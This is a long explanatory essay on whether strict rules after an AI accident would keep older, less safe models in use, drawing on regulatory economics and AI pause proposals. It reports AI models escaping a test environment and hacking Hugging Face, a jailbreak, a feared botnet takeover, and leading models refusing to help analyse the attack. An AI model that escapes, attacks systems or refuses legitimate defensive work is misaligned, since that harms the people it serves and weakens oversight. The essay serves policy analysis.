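# Could a backlash after an AI accident keep older, less safe AI systems in use?

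## The question and the background it needs

In debates over how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), lock-in means that older AI systems stay in use because rules or costs hold back safer replacements. The worry is that a serious accident could lead to lock-in by causing a backlash, a sharp public and political turn against AI. For example, an AI system might corrupt the dosing records of several hospitals, and patients might die. Legislators might then forbid companies to release any new AI model until a regulator has approved it, but exempt the models already on the market because hospitals, banks and software firms depend on them. If approvals took years, hospitals would keep using the old models while companies had newer ones in their laboratories that would make fewer such errors.

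Such a law would prolong the risk it was meant to reduce. The American lawyer Peter Huber made this argument about risk regulation in general in the early 1980s, and some people think nuclear power followed the pattern after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Something similar has happened once with AI, in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to disable its two newest models. The older Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted, and the government lifted the order within weeks.

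Some public hostility already exists. In a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by the newsletter Platformer, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. However, people can object to a data centre nearby without wanting the software it runs banned.

### Models, generations and safeguards

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on text, images and code. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but copying the resulting file takes almost none.

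A model generation is a group of models released at about the same time with similar abilities. Those abilities can improve greatly from one generation to the next. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people five minutes on average. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes.

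The line between one generation of models and the next is partly a matter of taste, however. Claude Fable 5 was one of the models that Anthropic disabled in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called it a "major-version-bump-deserving step change forward". The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), saw "another incremental improvement". Anyone who drafts a rule for "new models" has to settle that disagreement, and companies choose their own version numbers. The term frontier model, for one of the most capable models at a given time, is similarly loose. Third Way, another think tank, counted seven when it wrote its guide for lawmakers, and pointed out that the set keeps changing. An unchanged model can drop off the frontier when better ones appear.

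What can happen to a model after its launch depends on who holds the weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) defines release as giving the weights and code to a third party, and deployment as putting the model to use, for instance by offering it as a service like ChatGPT. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, which can change or withdraw it there for every user at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, so anyone can keep, run and alter the model, and no later order can recall every copy. Schneier estimates that open models trail the frontier by less than a year.

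The difference mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The leading American models kept refusing to examine the attack, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face could also run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so sensitive data did not have to leave the company.

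Those refusals came from safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing or helping with harm. Developers train some safeguards into the model and run others outside it. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic combined several layers for Fable 5, including monitoring and 30-day storage of customer data so that staff could detect misuse. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past safeguards. Someone who runs an open model at home needs one less, because they can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

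A new hosted model usually replaces an old one in stages. The developer first offers both models, then makes the new one the default in its own apps, which moves casual users over automatically. Businesses that have built products on the old model switch later, after checking that everything still works. Finally, the developer sets a retirement date and shuts the old model down. A ban on new releases would stop this process at the first stage, and a developer with no successor to sell would have a strong commercial reason to keep the old model running. If a model's weights are openly available, the developer can't shut down the copies other people have downloaded, with or without a ban.

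### The four tests

Harmful lock-in requires four things to be true together:

1. The restrictions fall harder on new systems than on old ones.
2. The new systems are safer.
3. The old systems stay in use.
4. The restrictions last.

A backlash that delays new AI models does this harm only if several conditions hold together. If any one fails, the harm disappears or becomes a different problem. Rules that bind old and new models equally may be expensive, but they give nobody a reason to keep using the old ones. If the new models are no safer, delay deprives people of some useful abilities and might even prevent an accident. If customers abandon the old model, or its developer retires it on schedule, the delay doesn't prolong its use. A restriction that ends after a few weeks has little time to do damage.

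A simple formula makes the dependence plain. Let $u$ be the amount of use per year that stays with the old model only because of the restriction, $t$ the number of years the restriction lasts, and $h_{old}$ and $h_{new}$ the expected harm per unit of use. Then

$$\text{extra harm} = u \times t \times (h_{old} - h_{new})$$

The first and third tests determine whether $u$ is above zero, the second determines the sign of the bracket, and the fourth is about $t$. In an invented example, the old model makes three serious errors per million tasks, the new one makes one, and a ban keeps 100 million tasks a year on the old model. A two-year ban would then cause 400 extra serious errors, and a three-week ban would cause about 12.

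The formula covers only work that would have moved from the old model to the new one. People also find new uses for a more capable model, and some of those uses cause accidents, so a restriction also prevents some accidents. The restriction could be worth having on balance even if lock-in is real and harmful.

### Three meanings of "safer"

The second test is harder to apply than it looks, because people use "safer" in at least three senses.

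A model can be safer because it misbehaves less. Such misbehavior is usually called misalignment, which Kahn and Forlini define as a model choosing actions that its user does not intend or want. The Hugging Face attack is an example. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) stresses that no human directed it.

A model can also be safer because it is harder to misuse. The danger here comes from a person, so safety depends on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. A perfectly obedient model would be easy to misuse, since it would also obey criminals.

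A model can also be safer because it can do less damage. A model that can manage only five-minute tasks won't be good at hacking, even if it behaves badly and has few safeguards. Older models will usually be safer in this sense, which is why some people want AI development to stop at its current level.

A new model can easily improve in the first two senses and get worse in the third. The senses also interact. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak behind the June order had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so (and the company had an obvious interest in the claim), attackers could still find those flaws after Fable 5 was taken away, using models that did less to stop them.

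### How the reactor comparison entered the AI debate

AI researchers first used Three Mile Island as an example of a warning shot, a limited accident that alerts people to a larger danger. The research group AI Impacts rates it a highly relevant precedent, but notes that the harm was too small to measure and that many planned nuclear plants had already been cancelled. Some people have used the comparison hopefully. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites nuclear power as evidence that a long pause is achievable. Kahn and Forlini likewise report that some security experts thought policymakers would not act until there was a "Three Mile Island for AI".

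More often the comparison serves as a warning about lost progress. A typical example is CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), which was carried in full by Just Security, an online journal of law and security. It cites a statistical estimate that links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and predicts that one large AI disaster could likewise destroy public trust and bring on heavy regulation. The losses it lists are delayed medicines, slower growth and an American lead lost to China. It does not claim that less safe AI would stay in service. One of its examples is evidence against this, since Germany shut all 17 of its reactors, including the old ones, after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

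Egan and colleagues repeated the warning in November 2025, and by 2026 it had reached the industry. Futurism, drawing on reporting by The Economist, described AI leaders as worried about a Chernobyl-style event. It also quoted the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who fears that AI could be abandoned after an accident, as airships were after the Hindenburg fire. That fear, too, differs from lock-in, because airships that no longer fly pose no danger. An article on the legal website Lawfare raised the concern that sudden jumps in ability could provoke "dangerous overreactions" and leave policymakers no option but a crackdown.

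*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same backlash and its damage to the nuclear industry's profits and expansion, but also treats American nuclear power as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, which afterwards raised safety standards across the industry. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj urges AI companies to follow that example before they lose their credibility. This matters for lock-in because if operators make old systems safer after an accident, the safety gap between old and new systems narrows, and keeping the old ones does less harm.

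Trevor Klee came nearest to making the full claim, in a 2022 essay for a forecasting prize. He observed that the United States authorized no new reactor construction between 1979 and 2012, and that investors therefore had little reason to back new types of reactor, such as the molten salt design. This covers half of the argument, that better designs never got built, but Klee did not say that older, less safe reactors kept running in their place. For AI, he predicted only a delay of at least a few decades before machines reach human-level general intelligence.

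In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objected that AI companies were asking for nuclear-style licensing of future systems while insisting that existing ones needed no regulation. This is the imbalance in the first test, though her complaint was that existing systems escaped scrutiny despite well-documented harms. After the June order, the law professor Peter Swire told Scientific American that blocking the best tools for defenders would leave everyone "in a less safe place". He was talking about banks and other critical infrastructure that need strong AI to find security holes in their own systems, not about the hazards of the older models themselves. *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, calls the most likely forms of a pause "a huge safety setback".

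The scholarly literature has the same gap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this work concerns bombs and treaties. Reactor safety belongs to the last area, which Hatz calls relatively new, and its lessons are about safety culture, strong regulators, liability, and incident reporting. None of these lessons is about restrictions on new reactors keeping old ones in service. The review does use the phrase "lock in", but to describe one nation securing a technological advantage over its rivals.

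Hatz describes one proposal that could meet the first test almost by accident. Under "affirmative safety", a principle borrowed from nuclear regulation, developers must demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below a set threshold. Whether this would produce lock-in depends on whether the rule is drafted to cover developers of models already in use as well.

Hatz also argues that we can learn as much from the differences between AI and nuclear technology as from the similarities. One important difference here is the cost of replacement. A new reactor design needs a new power station, which is enormously expensive, so old reactors might have stayed in use even under lenient rules. Replacing an AI model is cheap by comparison, because a data centre that runs an old model can often run its successor. If old models did stay in use after an accident, the rules would therefore be a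 more likely cause than the cost of building.

Nobody has established the whole claim for AI, so the case has to be put together from several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Economic theory can explain why stricter rules for new products encourage people to keep old ones, but not how strong the effect would be for AI. The histories of reactors, medicines and genetically modified crops can show whether it happened elsewhere, although Hatz reports other scholars' caution that history offers no direct counterfactual and often only a single case. The events of 2026 show how governments acted in the first weeks after an AI alarm, but they may act differently after many deaths. Safety tests compare old and new models directly, though only on the dangers that testers thought to look for. Retirement records show how long developers keep old models going while they have new ones to sell,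 and under a ban they would have no new ones to sell. The text of a law settles which models it covers today, but not how legislators would amend it in the month after an accident.

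## Economic theory: why strict rules for new products can keep old ones in use

People keep an old product for longer when its replacement becomes more expensive or harder to get. In the 1980s, lawyers and economists worked out what this means for safety and pollution rules, and economists have since checked the predictions against records of cars, power plants and factories. There is fairly good evidence that owners keep old equipment longer, but weaker evidence that the delay made pollution worse.

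### Permission for the new, correction for the old

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, divided American risk regulation into two procedures. Under screening, a maker needs permission to sell a product and must first show that it is safe. Standard setting applies to products already in use, and the government agency must show that a hazard needs reducing. Congress had mostly assigned screening to new products and standard setting to old ones. For example, agencies set standards for cars and coal burning but screened aircraft and nuclear plants.

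The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous something is. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused to let the federal workplace safety agency restrict benzene, an industrial chemical, without first showing that it posed a "significant risk". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, can reject a new food additive because its maker has not proved it safe. The same lack of evidence can therefore block a new chemical while an old one stays in use.

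Costs and delays also favour old products. Huber gives the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests for its licence. If the manufacturer expects to earn only $19 million from it, nobody will submit it for review, however safe it is. While the agency deliberates, the maker of a new product earns nothing from it and uses up patent time, whereas the maker of an old product can put off the expense of complying. Laws on old hazards also tend to limit how much an agency can make an industry spend. The Supreme Court approved a cotton-dust standard that the agency estimated would leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter one would have cost the industry too much.

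Huber thought legislators preferred to regulate new products more strictly than old ones because people harmed by strict rules for old products know they are being harmed. Factory owners have to pay for changes, and customers lose things they are used to. People who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market usually don't know what they lost. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, adds that established companies often want strict rules for newcomers because the expense keeps competitors out. He also gives two legitimate reasons for stricter rules for new products. Builders can often fit pollution controls more cheaply in a new plant than in an old one, and changing the rules for people who have already invested seems unfair.

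These pressures would probably exist after an AI accident too. Hospitals could lobby to keep their current model, but the patients a newer model would have saved from an error could not lobby for it, because nobody could identify them in advance.

Huber concluded that too much risk regulation makes life more dangerous. This follows only if new products replace old ones instead of adding to them, and are safer. He believed both, and wrote that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". His favourite example is artificial sweeteners. The FDA took ten years to approve aspartame, while Congress passed a special act to keep saccharin legal, although scientists suspected it carried some risk. The FDA could not lawfully have approved aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin. Huber wanted agencies to judge each new product against whatever it would replace.

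However, Huber mostly asserts, rather than shows, that new products are safer. The United States had banned the sweetener cyclamate and allowed saccharin, while Canada had done the opposite, so one of them had banned the safer product, but Huber doesn't know which. He also declines to say whether nuclear power or coal is safer. These examples are good evidence that regulators failed to compare alternatives, but they don't show that the comparison would usually favour the newer product. The premise that newer products are safer is even more doubtful for AI, since some people think models become more dangerous as they improve.

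Huber also suggested that strict rules can lead to stricter ones, because the public infers from them that the product must be dangerous and demands more. The new rules then look like further proof of danger. He offered no measurements of this, but if it happened with AI, a freeze that legislators meant to be short could last a long time.

### Why owners keep old machines when new ones cost more

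Economists use the term vintage-differentiated regulation for rules that are stricter for products that entered the market later. The most common kind is grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market from rules that new ones must meet. Stavins explains the consequences with a simple model of a company that owns machines.

Each machine earns net revenue of $NR$ a year. Maintenance costs $C(t)$ a year when the machine is $t$ years old, and this cost rises with age. If the interest rate is $r$, the purchase price is $M$ and the machine's working life is $T$, the company will buy the machine as long as its discounted lifetime earnings cover the price:

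$$\int_0^T [NR - C(t)]\,e^{-rt}\,dt \;\geq\; M$$

The company also has to decide when to retire the machine. If it replaces each worn-out machine with another one for ever, the whole series is worth

$$\Pi = \frac{\int_0^T [NR - C(t)]\,e^{-rt}\,dt - M}{1 - e^{-rT}}$$

and the most profitable retirement age satisfies

$$NR - C(T) = r\,\Pi$$

So the company should keep a machine until its yearly profit falls to the interest the company could earn on the value of a new series of machines. In a perfectly competitive industry, companies keep adding machines until $\Pi$ is zero. The condition then becomes $C(T) = NR$, so owners retire a machine when its maintenance cost equals its revenue.

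Suppose a law requires expensive pollution controls on new machines only. $M$ goes up, so at current prices a new machine no longer pays for itself. Companies buy fewer new machines, the industry produces less, and the price of its product rises until $NR$ is high enough to cover the new $M$. Owners of old machines also earn the higher revenue, without paying for controls. Their maintenance costs take longer to reach their revenue, so they run their machines longer.

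In a hypothetical example that ignores interest, a machine costs $50,000 and its yearly maintenance grows by $1,000 for every year of its age. Its working life is then 10 years, and it must earn $10,000 a year. If pollution controls raise its price by 25%, to $62,500, the working life rises to about 11.2 years. The increase is fairly small because working life in this example grows only with the square root of the price. A ban on new machines has a much larger effect, because owners can't buy a replacement at any price and keep the old machines going until maintenance costs more than customers will pay.

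Keeping old machines longer does not always increase pollution, because the new machines that companies do buy are cleaner. But Stavins, following the economist Howard Gruenspecht, shows that a stricter rule for new machines can raise total pollution for a while. This can happen if new machines would have been cleaner than old ones even without the rule, because each purchase the rule prevents then keeps a dirtier machine in use.

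Economists now call the longer life of old goods the Gruenspecht effect. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe is the first formal proof. In their model everyone owns either a new car or a used one, and anything that raises the price of new cars lowers the share of old cars that owners scrap. In a second version, where people can go without a car, used cars still make up a larger share of the fleet, but their total number may rise or fall because some people give up driving. Likewise, if customers responded to a freeze by giving work back to human staff, older AI systems would make up a larger share of the systems in use, but their total use might rise or fall.

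### Cars

It makes sense to scrap a broken car if the repair would cost more than the difference between the car's value in working order and its value as scrap. In a hypothetical example, a car is worth $3,000 in working order and $500 as scrap, and the repair costs $2,700. The owner would scrap it, because the difference is only $2,500. If new exhaust rules make new cars more expensive, more people shop for used ones, and the same car might be worth $3,300 in working order. The difference is then $2,800, so the repair is worth doing and the car stays on the road.

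To find out whether this was enough to increase pollution, Gruenspecht estimated how strongly sales and scrapping respond to prices. He combined the results with an independent estimate of how much the 1981 American exhaust standards added to the cost of a new car. According to Stavins's account, the standards reduced new-car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than in a baseline without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% below the baseline and hydrocarbons were 15% below.

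Gruenspecht published these figures in 1982, so most of them are projections. Even if they are accurate, they describe a small harm that lasts a few years, followed by a larger benefit. The benefit came because the standards made each new car cleaner, and clean cars gradually replaced dirty ones. An AI freeze would produce a similar benefit only if developers used the time to make the next models safer than they would otherwise have been, or if the approval process forced them to.

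In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem measured more directly how scrapping responds to a car's value, using American registrations and used-car prices from 1999 to 2009. Higher petrol prices lower the resale value of cars that use a lot of fuel and raise that of economical ones, which let them separate the effect of a car's value from other influences on scrapping. When a car's value rose by 1%, the rate at which owners scrapped that model fell by about 0.7%. They then used this figure to simulate fuel-economy standards, which apply only to new cars, and found that 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings would be lost because people kept used cars longer. That loss is substantial, but most of the savings would remain.

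The longer record of exhaust standards favours strict rules even more. Jacobsen and colleagues found that pollution per mile from new American cars had fallen by more than 99% since standards began in the 1960s, and that the standards had caused between half and all of the fall. Yet in Colorado in 2014, cars more than ten years old produced 70% to 80% of the air pollution from cars. Most states charged lower registration fees for older cars. The owner of an 18-year-old car paid $40 a year less than the owner of a four-year-old one, though the older car did about $700 more damage.

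In simulations by Jacobsen and colleagues, bringing forward a later round of exhaust standards by one year produced a gain of $20 billion to $30 billion. Registration fees based on the damage done by each age and type of car produced a gain of about $300 billion, mostly because owners scrapped old cars. Charging those fees only on new cars made society worse off. The standards were therefore well worth having despite the Gruenspecht effect, but the government missed a bigger gain by not targeting old cars too.

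### Power plants and factories

A coal plant can run for half a century, so delaying its replacement matters more than delaying a car's. The American Clean Air Act required expensive pollution controls on new plants but not on existing ones. Lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out and be replaced by clean ones.

*What's Old Is New* (Hsu 2006) shows why this was optimistic. A full set of controls added about 25% to the cost of a new plant, raising the cost of a 600-megawatt plant from roughly $600 million to $750 million. Closing an exempt old plant therefore meant giving up an advantage worth at least $150 million. Only 10 of the 263 coal plants covered by the law's 1990 amendments closed in the following decade, although natural gas was cheap. Hsu acknowledges that the way states regulated electricity prices may also partly explain why so few closed.

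According to Stavins, Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady found in a 1988 statistical study that companies invested less in new plants where air rules were stricter, and concluded that the delay in retiring old plants had harmed the environment. In *Differential Environmental Regulation*, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) used data from 1969 to 1983 on 44 private electricity companies and found that regulation had made the companies' equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of 24.6% (Stavins gives it as "more than 22 percent"). But the extra age had no statistically significant effect on sulphur dioxide emissions, which would have been 34.6% higher without regulation.

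The rules were stricter for new coal plants, and old ones stayed in use. Stavins suggests that this delay in replacing them did little harm because the new plants were not much better. Earlier research had found that coal plants became steadily more fuel-efficient in the 1960s but stopped improving in the 1970s, so a plant from 1965 may have been about as clean as its replacement would have been without the law.

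Evidence from factories supports the theory more strongly. Becker and Henderson (1997), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, used census records of American plants from 1963 to 1992 in four industries, including organic chemicals and plastics. Each year the government lists the counties that fail its air-quality standards, and new plants in those counties must install the cleanest equipment available, whatever the price. Becker and Henderson compared each county with itself over time and found that being listed reduced the number of new plants by 26% to 45%, depending on the industry. Older plants with exempt equipment were more likely to survive. In the published version, *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, they concluded that the exemptions had contributed to environmental damage.

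They also found that strict rules favored new plants owned by small, single-plant firms, which often escaped attention because inspectors concentrated on large plants. In metal container manufacturing, the number of new plants owned by larger companies fell from 106 in 1967–72 to 45 in 1987–92, while the number of new single-plant firms hardly changed. Customers of a restricted industry can therefore turn to lightly supervised newcomers as well as to old suppliers. In AI, the newcomer might be an open model without safeguards.

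Rules can also change how people use existing equipment. Running a scrubber, the device that removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's smoke, costs money. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Timothy Stanton which found that, when demand was low, electricity companies cut back their new plants with scrubbers and ran the old, dirty ones at full capacity. Even without a freeze, customers who could still choose an old AI model might likewise use it instead of a new one if the new model's safeguards made it respond slowly or refuse requests readily.

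The attempt to stop owners from rebuilding exempt plants bit by bit created a further problem. Under a programme called New Source Review, a plant lost its exemption if the owner made a "major modification". Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describe how Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more efficient and reliable design. A federal official ruled that this counted as a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output to its previous level to avoid installing the full controls.

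Bushnell and Wolfram found some evidence that the risk of losing exempt status made companies spend less on their old plants, but no effect on fuel efficiency. Their evidence on plant lifetimes is only suggestive. Plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to close than others, except where the surrounding areas were also strict and the owner had nowhere cheaper to build a replacement.

The turbine case matters for AI because developers can change a model after releasing it. A retrofit is a safety improvement to a system already in use. If an AI law exempted existing models but treated any large change as a new release, a developer would have to weigh the benefits of a retrofit against the risk of losing the exemption. The law could then delay safety improvements to old models as well as the release of new ones.

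Hsu thought the rules were unlikely to have increased sulphur dioxide emissions overall, because scrubbers removed 85% to 90% of the gas, but he thought an increase was entirely possible with less effective devices. Stavins called the research he reviewed "rather sparse", but he was confident that stricter rules for new equipment slow replacement and raise costs. He also found that they slow environmental progress in some cases. Such rules seem to raise pollution above what it would be with no regulation only in exceptional cases.

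### When the harm is likely to be large

Stavins lists several conditions that probably make such rules more damaging, and says that economists still need to measure their importance. The first is that the product normally stays in use for a long time. A rule can add many years to the life of a machine that owners would have kept for 40 years anyway, but it can add less to the life of a product that people replace every two years. AI models are closer to the short-lived product, at least while their developers have newer models to sell.

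Delaying replacement also does more harm when each generation is much cleaner than the last. Because AI changes quickly, a freeze could become harmful within months, but only if the changes make AI safer. The harm also grows when old equipment gets dirtier with age, as cars do when their exhaust controls break down.

Stavins expects strict rules for new equipment to delay replacement more in competitive markets, where companies can't pass on their costs and have to save money by keeping old equipment longer. He had no direct test of this, but suggested comparing states that had opened their electricity markets to competition with states that had not.

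Finally, the form of a rule affects how much it discourages new products. One of Stavins's examples is a gas turbine that produces both electricity and useful heat and pollutes very little. The law still required extra equipment to clean its exhaust, at a cost of more than $25,000 for each ton of pollution removed. Existing plants could have removed a ton for between a 75th and a 25th of that. A rule that limited pollution and let companies choose how to meet the limit would have discouraged the turbine less. Stavins also favours a cap on total pollution with permits that companies can trade, because a ton from an old plant then costs its owner as much as a ton from a new one. An AI law could try to treat old and new models alike by making developers equally liable for the harm their models cause, whatever the release date.

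### An invented example of an AI freeze

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Businesses use an AI model for 100 million tasks a month. The old model causes 10 serious failures per million tasks, and a new one would cause 4. After an accident, the government forbids new releases for six months.

The old model causes 1,000 serious failures a month and the new one would cause 400, so the freeze causes 600 extra failures a month and 3,600 in all. Now suppose that 10% of the tasks move to an unguarded model that causes 30 failures per million tasks. This might be an open model that someone has stripped of its safeguards.

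| | Failures per month | Extra failures over six months |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks on the new model (no freeze) | 400 | – |
| All tasks on the old model | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 90% on the old model, 10% on the unguarded one | 1,200 | 4,800 |

The unguarded model handles only a tenth of the work, but it adds a third to the harm caused by the freeze. Rule makers would therefore need to know what frustrated customers use instead, as well as how safe the old model is.

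The calculation assumes that every customer would have switched to the new model on the day of its release. A slower changeover affects the timing of the harm more than its size. If customers would have switched evenly over six months, the freeze would cause 1,800 extra failures while it lasted and another 1,800 in the six months after it ended, because the changeover would start half a year late. Repairing the old model would affect the total more. If the developer reduced its failure rate to 7 per million at the start of the freeze, the extra failures would fall from 3,600 to 1,800.

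But the freeze may also prevent accidents. In the case with the unguarded model, it still reduces total harm if it prevents expected accident harm equivalent to more than 800 ordinary failures a month. If an accident were as bad as 100,000 ordinary failures, the freeze would have to lower its monthly probability by more than 0.8 percentage points (1 in 125). If the accident were as bad as ten million ordinary failures, a reduction of just over 0.008 percentage points (1 in 12,500) would be enough.

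People who disagree about an AI freeze may therefore agree entirely about lock-in. Someone who worries mainly about everyday errors will see 4,800 needless failures, while someone who thinks a new model could cause a catastrophe will consider those failures worth accepting to avoid that risk. Better measurement of the old model's error rate won't change the second person's mind.

### Where software differs from machines

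The economic model of replacement fits AI only in part, mainly because model weights do not wear out. Firms retire machines because maintenance costs rise, but if $C(t)$ stays flat, a developer following the rule $C(T) = NR$ might never retire an AI model. Developers normally retire a model when a better one succeeds it, so a freeze on new models could prolong an old model's use more effectively than a pollution rule prolongs a power plant's. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous as attackers discover new jailbreaks.

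Another large difference is that AI models can be copied. Nobody can make more 1975 cars, so when more people want used cars, the price rises, and every crash shrinks the stock. But a company can run as many copies of an old AI model as its computers allow, so during a freeze the model could gain users who had never tried it before.

Another difference is that every new coal plant needs its own scrubber, whereas an AI developer would pay for one approval and spread the expense over all its customers. A $20 million test would hardly raise the price of a model with millions of users, so the main obstacle for the most popular models would be delayed or refused approval. But the same test could stop a small firm from releasing a specialised medical model, as in Huber's pesticide example.

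Most of these differences make lock-in stronger while a restriction lasts, but AI should recover faster afterwards. New power plants take years to build, and thousands of car owners each decide separately when to scrap their old cars. The developer of a hosted model could move its casual users to a successor within days of getting permission. Open models are more like the old cars, because their users decide separately when to switch.

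Finally, the economists measured pollution from machines that did the same job. Old and new power plants can be compared fairly by tons of sulphur dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour, but if only a new AI model can do a task, there is no older system's failure rate to compare it with.

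## The argument that stopping at today's models would be safer

A new AI model does its predecessor's work, but it can also do other things, some of them dangerous. The worry about lock-in is based on treating the new model only as a replacement. That works for a new nuclear reactor, which makes the same electricity as the old one, so people are safer after the switch if it is less likely to melt down. Many people who want to slow or stop AI development think a new model's added dangers outweigh any improvement in its behaviour, so they want restrictions in order to keep society on models it already knows.

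### Why a better-behaved model could do more harm

Expected damage depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much harm it can do when it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, applied this reasoning to the July attack on Hugging Face. He accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and cost little, but he thought that a group of AI agents with similar misalignment and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

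Suppose the July attack cost $10 million (an invented figure) and a later one would cost $100 billion. Even if the later model were 1,000 times less likely to attack, its expected damage would be ten times as high. Amodei's forecast is a judgement and could easily be wrong, but the example shows that a lower rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to make a model safer.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far abilities advance. During a pause there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues. The lock-in worry is only about state hazard. Someone could therefore agree that the old model is riskier to use than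 its successor would turn out to be, and still think training the successor is reckless.

In Gan's model, the monthly state hazard is

$$h(F)\,e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the model's ability, $h(F)$ is the danger it would pose without protection, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding $\ln 2$ to $S$ halves the danger. If a new model would be eight times as dangerous as the old one without better safety methods, researchers must halve the danger three times just to break even.

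But that comparison leaves the old model with the safety methods it had at its release. Gan assumes that research done during a pause also protects the model already in use. If so, the old model with the latest safety methods is less dangerous than the new model with the same methods, because the old model can do less. For this kind of danger, lock-in is harmful only if developers can't or don't add some safety improvements to old models.

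The two sides are partly worried about different accidents. Gan is modelling an irreversible loss of human control over AI, a danger that plausibly grows as AI becomes more capable. Ordinary mistakes often become less common as capability increases. A more capable model will probably make fewer errors in a hospital's dosing records, and safety methods can't fully make up for an older model's lack of skill.

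### How far the proposals would go

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to buy time but did not ask for an immediate pause. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, commented that at the current pace there would be new models every couple of weeks that "significantly increase the consequences of model misuse and misalignment". Nothing in the statement would restrict models already on sale.

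Amodei signed it too, and his September essay goes further, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company and governments coordinating the pace. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The evaluators would examine finished models as well as training, but the main effect on customers would be a longer wait for each new model.

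In August, Senator Bernie Sanders urged the heads of AI companies to pause development voluntarily (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). In September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The agency would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Its powers could therefore cover models already in use, although much would depend on what it counted as dangerous.

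The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, wants a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that might last for decades. It would ban new training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and most research that makes general-purpose models more capable, but people could keep using current models.

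The treaty would deliberately come close to locking in today's models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Under the treaty, people could go on running it, but nobody could use that much computing power to train a safer replacement. Smaller training runs would remain legal, some under monitoring, so developers could probably still make some repairs. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of better models because many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%.

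Some proponents of a halt want it to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, they write, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise proposes letting minimal-risk systems run during a moratorium. A freeze after a serious accident might come too late, because the model that caused the accident would already be in use. If that model could cause a catastrophe, the case for a halt would not support a law that banned its successors but left it running.

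### Can safety research advance without newer models?

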